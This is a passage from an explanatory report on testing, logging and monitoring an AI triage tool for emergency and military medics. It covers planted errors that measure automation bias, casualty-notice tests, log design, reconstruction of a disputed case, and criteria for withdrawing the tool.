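Waiting for natural errors takes too long if the tool is good, so testers plant wrong recommendations. If half of all recommendations were wrong, 240 decisions would contain the 120 errors, but the medics would soon stop trusting the tool. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, which is a reasonable compromise. The study had 35 participants and 12 narrated cases of time-critical emergencies. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

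The types of error planted in a test matter as much as their number. An explanation can help a medic notice a faulty reading, but it may reassure her when the readings are right and the tool has missed an injury it can't detect. A vendor could get a good result by planting only faulty readings, so the buyer should ask for results by type of error. The test should also include correct recommendations with wrong explanations, because a medic who spots the mistake may reject good advice.

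In an exercise, time pressure should come from the number of casualties rather than a clock on the screen. New casualties can keep arriving while the medic works, so that slow decisions leave people waiting. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that time pressure made over-reliance more severe but not significantly more frequent. It cautions that its fixed countdown may not have produced the behaviour that a heavy caseload would. The timing of the pressure also matters. According to *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), earlier studies found that people rely on AI more when they have little time to observe before the advice appears, and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards.

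One exercise can't show what happens after months of use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the software warned them. Operators could improve in the same way, but they could also become careless, so the service should repeat the test after a few months.

To judge whether a recommendation was wrong, testers need to know the right triage category. In an exercise, the organisers know it because they scripted the injuries. With real patients, experts should agree on the category without seeing the tool's output. Agreement can be hard to reach. In the primary care study, two people who rated clinical errors had agreement scores of only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The results should list disputed cases separately.

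Test reports also need to separate over-triage from under-triage. Suppose 20 of the 40 wrong recommendations in the invented test were too low and 20 were too high. The medics might catch 8 of the low ones without explanations and 2 with them, but catch 4 of the high ones with or without explanations. The totals would still be 12 without explanations and 6 with them, but each of the 6 additional missed errors would leave a badly injured person waiting.

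Even a cautious tool can shift errors towards missed treatment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions made them less accurate, and hiding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy. But when the AI gave no prediction, the clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. Testers should check that medics don't read a grey pin, which means "go and look", as a sign that the casualty can wait.

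An average can hide the results for children, women, people with dark skin and people in enemy uniforms. If one in ten casualties is a child, a test of 600 decisions includes only about 12 wrong recommendations about children. The buyer can add more cases with children or state that the test can't show whether the explanations are safe for them.

### Checking whether casualties understood the notice

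Only 3 of the 82 studies in the review evaluated how people who had experienced a health condition dealt with explanations, so a service will probably have to test its own notice.

It can do this in the same exercise. Some role players hear the notice and others don't, and afterwards an interviewer asks each of them:

1. Did a computer help to decide the order?
2. Who makes the final decision?
3. What should you do if you get worse?
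4. Is the computer watching you while you wait?

The last question tests for the most dangerous misunderstanding, which is that the computer will notice everything. A casualty who believes this may not call for help. The organisers can also tell some role players halfway through the exercise that their breathing has become harder, and see whether they call out. Their behaviour is better evidence than their interview answers. If 45 of 50 people answer a question correctly, the plausible range for the true rate is about 78% to 97%, so a small exercise can reveal a bad notice but can't prove that a notice works for nearly everyone.

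Asking people whether the notice is good would show much less than testing it. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, worked with a panel of staff, patients, caregivers and students at a Geneva hospital. Of the 29 people who answered the first questionnaire, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, yet 25 rated it important or very important. Healthy volunteers in a quiet room are the easiest audience, so the test should include noise, people who speak other languages, and people with hearing loss.

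### What to record

Once the tool is in use, there are no organisers who know the right answers, and investigators have to work from what the system stored. Lee and colleagues want the ATRACT team to be able to trace which data and which model or rules produced a recommendation, and to have people verify the errors it records. Their checklist doesn't specify a log format. For a triage tool, the record could look like this:

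| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Each value with its time and source, including whether a person or a sensor measured it |
| Missing data | "Not measured", "sensor failed" and "too old" as separate entries, plus any value the software filled in |
| Version | The model, the threshold between categories and the display software |
| Recommendation | Category and probability, even if nobody opened it |
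| Explanation as shown | The exact words and colours on the screen, and when they appeared |
| Operator's action | Confirmed, changed or no response, with the time and the person; a reason, which she can add later |
| Notice | Given, not given or not able, and in which language |
| Re-triage | Who asked, what had changed, when someone checked and what they found |

The service should store the explanation it showed instead of regenerating it later. If an update has since added "Check pulse" to the screen, a regenerated explanation would include an instruction the medic never saw.

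*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a common format for recording every use of AI in medicine. Its nine fields are a header, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal data such as confidence scores, the outputs, the outcomes and user feedback. Most of the items above fit into these fields, but a triage service would have to add the notice and requests for re-triage. The outcome field is well worth adopting, because nobody can tell which recommendations were wrong without the hospital's findings. MedLog also creates each record when the model starts, so runs that crash are still recorded.

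### Reconstructing a disputed decision

Casualty C complains that a medic left him waiting for nearly half an hour although he felt faint. The hospital later found internal bleeding. The tool used the invented formula from earlier, and the log contains these entries:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Sensors | Breathing 31, pulse 118 |
| 14:02:30 | Medic | Obeys commands, can't walk; notice given |
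| 14:02:31 | Tablet, version 2.3 | 38%. Screen: "DELAYED. Breathing 31. Can't walk. Borderline: immediate if pulse is over 120. Check pulse." |
| 14:02:33 | Medic | Confirmed; no pulse count entered |
| 14:11:00 | Pulse sensor | Pulse 126; no connection to the tablet |
| 14:12:10 | Tablet | Pulse reading over ten minutes old; prompt to re-triage |
| 14:15:00 | Firefighter | Casualty feels faint and asks for a check |
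| 14:26:00 | Tablet | Connection restored, pulse 126 received: 67%, immediate; alert |
| 14:28:00 | Medic | Pulse 128 by hand; changed to immediate |

The investigator first runs version 2.3 on the stored readings. Fast breathing and inability to walk give −3.0 + 1.6 + 0.9 = −0.5, or 38%, so the tablet calculated the category correctly. A pulse of 126 adds 1.2 and raises the result to 67%. The software did what its developers intended, although the formula doesn't include bleeding.

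The medic confirmed after two seconds. At four words a second, she had time to read the category and the reasons but not "Check pulse". Perhaps she had already counted the casualty's pulse and didn't enter the result, so the investigator has to ask her. The designers might also move the instruction higher up the screen.

The lost connection delayed the new recommendation by 15 minutes. By then casualty C had asked for help. Under the times suggested earlier, someone should have checked his new symptom within ten minutes, but the check came after 13. His complaint about the delay is justified, but the log for another casualty shows that the same medic was treating heavy bleeding from 14:04 to 14:27. An investigator who looked only at casualty C's entries might have blamed the medic for ignoring him, when the service had failed to assign anyone else to answer such requests.

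The log doesn't show whether the pulse was really 118 at 14:02, or whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

### Offline devices, privacy and combat

Casualty C's sensor kept its reading until the connection returned. Noori and colleagues likewise recommend that devices in clinics with unreliable networks store records locally and synchronise them later. Each entry then needs both the time of measurement and the time of arrival. The devices should also compare clocks whenever they connect. If the sensor's clock had been 20 minutes slow, the higher pulse would seem to have come before the first recommendation. Corrections should be new entries that leave the old ones in place. If a vehicle might burn or a tablet might get lost, a second device should hold a short copy with the category, time, model version and action.

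Storing references to patient data instead of the data itself limits what a thief can read. MedLog supports this, and it works well for video. For a pulse or a breathing rate, a reference can mislead an investigator if somebody later corrects the hospital record, because it would then lead to a value the model never used. The few numbers behind a triage category are small enough to store directly in encrypted form. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping system logs may be too short for someone who spends those months in hospital, so the service should keep a small summary for longer and delete the video earlier.

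The log contains information about operators too, and managers shouldn't use it to rank nurses by how often they override the software. Access should depend on a person's job, and the service should record who opens the log. Casualties should be able to get a copy of the entries about them.

In combat, the times and positions in a log could lead an enemy to the wounded or their medics. Lee and colleagues list this among the risks that need safeguards, along with electronic interference. A device can use casualty numbers instead of names, leave exact positions out of anything it transmits, and wait to send the full record until radio contact is safe. A medic should be able to erase a tablet before capture, but this may destroy the only evidence of a mistake, which is another reason to keep a second copy.

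Someone with enough inputs and outputs from detailed logs can also build a copy of the model. The invented formula has only sixteen combinations of findings, so a captured log that covered all of them would let an enemy reproduce every category and perhaps work out which sensor to jam. The army can keep the model's internal data in a separate store away from the front.

### When to change or withdraw the tool

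Records are only useful if someone reads them. In a three-month trial of MedLog at an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged predictions from software that warned of circulatory and respiratory failure in 212 admissions. Even among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory test was under 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Clinicians could have mistaken the drop for recovery. An earlier check had found only a minor effect, partly because the software's developers had excluded periods with missing measurements. A triage tool could likewise make a casualty seem to improve when nobody has taken new measurements.

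In the Bern records, the software was also worse at predicting circulatory failure in women than in men. The gap briefly crossed a warning threshold and then shrank, probably because some periods included few patients. A service should therefore investigate a sudden gap at once, but look at more cases before deciding that the model has changed.

Operators' behaviour is harder to interpret, and a service should not treat every ignored alert as a sign of distrust. In a hospital in Vietnam, staff were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest tetanus patients, perhaps because they could already see how ill those patients were. In the primary care study, the clinicians who most often left serious warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end, which suggested that they had stopped engaging with the tool. A manager who sees this pattern should first talk to the operators and check their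 workload.

If the tool and the medic both wrongly class a casualty as minor, the error won't appear in the alert log. To find these cases, the service needs hospital outcomes and the random examinations of green and yellow casualties suggested earlier. If 60 such examinations find no under-triage, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The service should agree in advance what it will do about each kind of problem, and who has the authority to do it:

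| What the records or exercises show | Response |
|---|---|
| Missing data appears as normal, or the explanation doesn't match the stored inputs | Switch off recommendations the same day |
| Serious harm from a fault that could happen again | Suspend the tool until developers have fixed and retested it |
| More under-triage than the agreed limit | Stop recommending lower categories and show only the measurements |
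| A lasting gap in errors for one group of casualties | Use another method for that group |
| Operators catch fewer planted errors with explanations than without | Change or remove the explanations, even if the tool stays |
| Operators confirm faster than anyone can read | Add staff or reduce the number of reviews |
| A new model version, sensor or type of incident | Repeat the relevant tests before use |

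A service can test the explanations on a working system without removing the tool. The Bern software was part of a trial in which hospital units switched between periods with and without its alerts. An ambulance service could similarly switch explanations on and off by shift, in random order, while every operator keeps the recommendations and the warnings about missing data.
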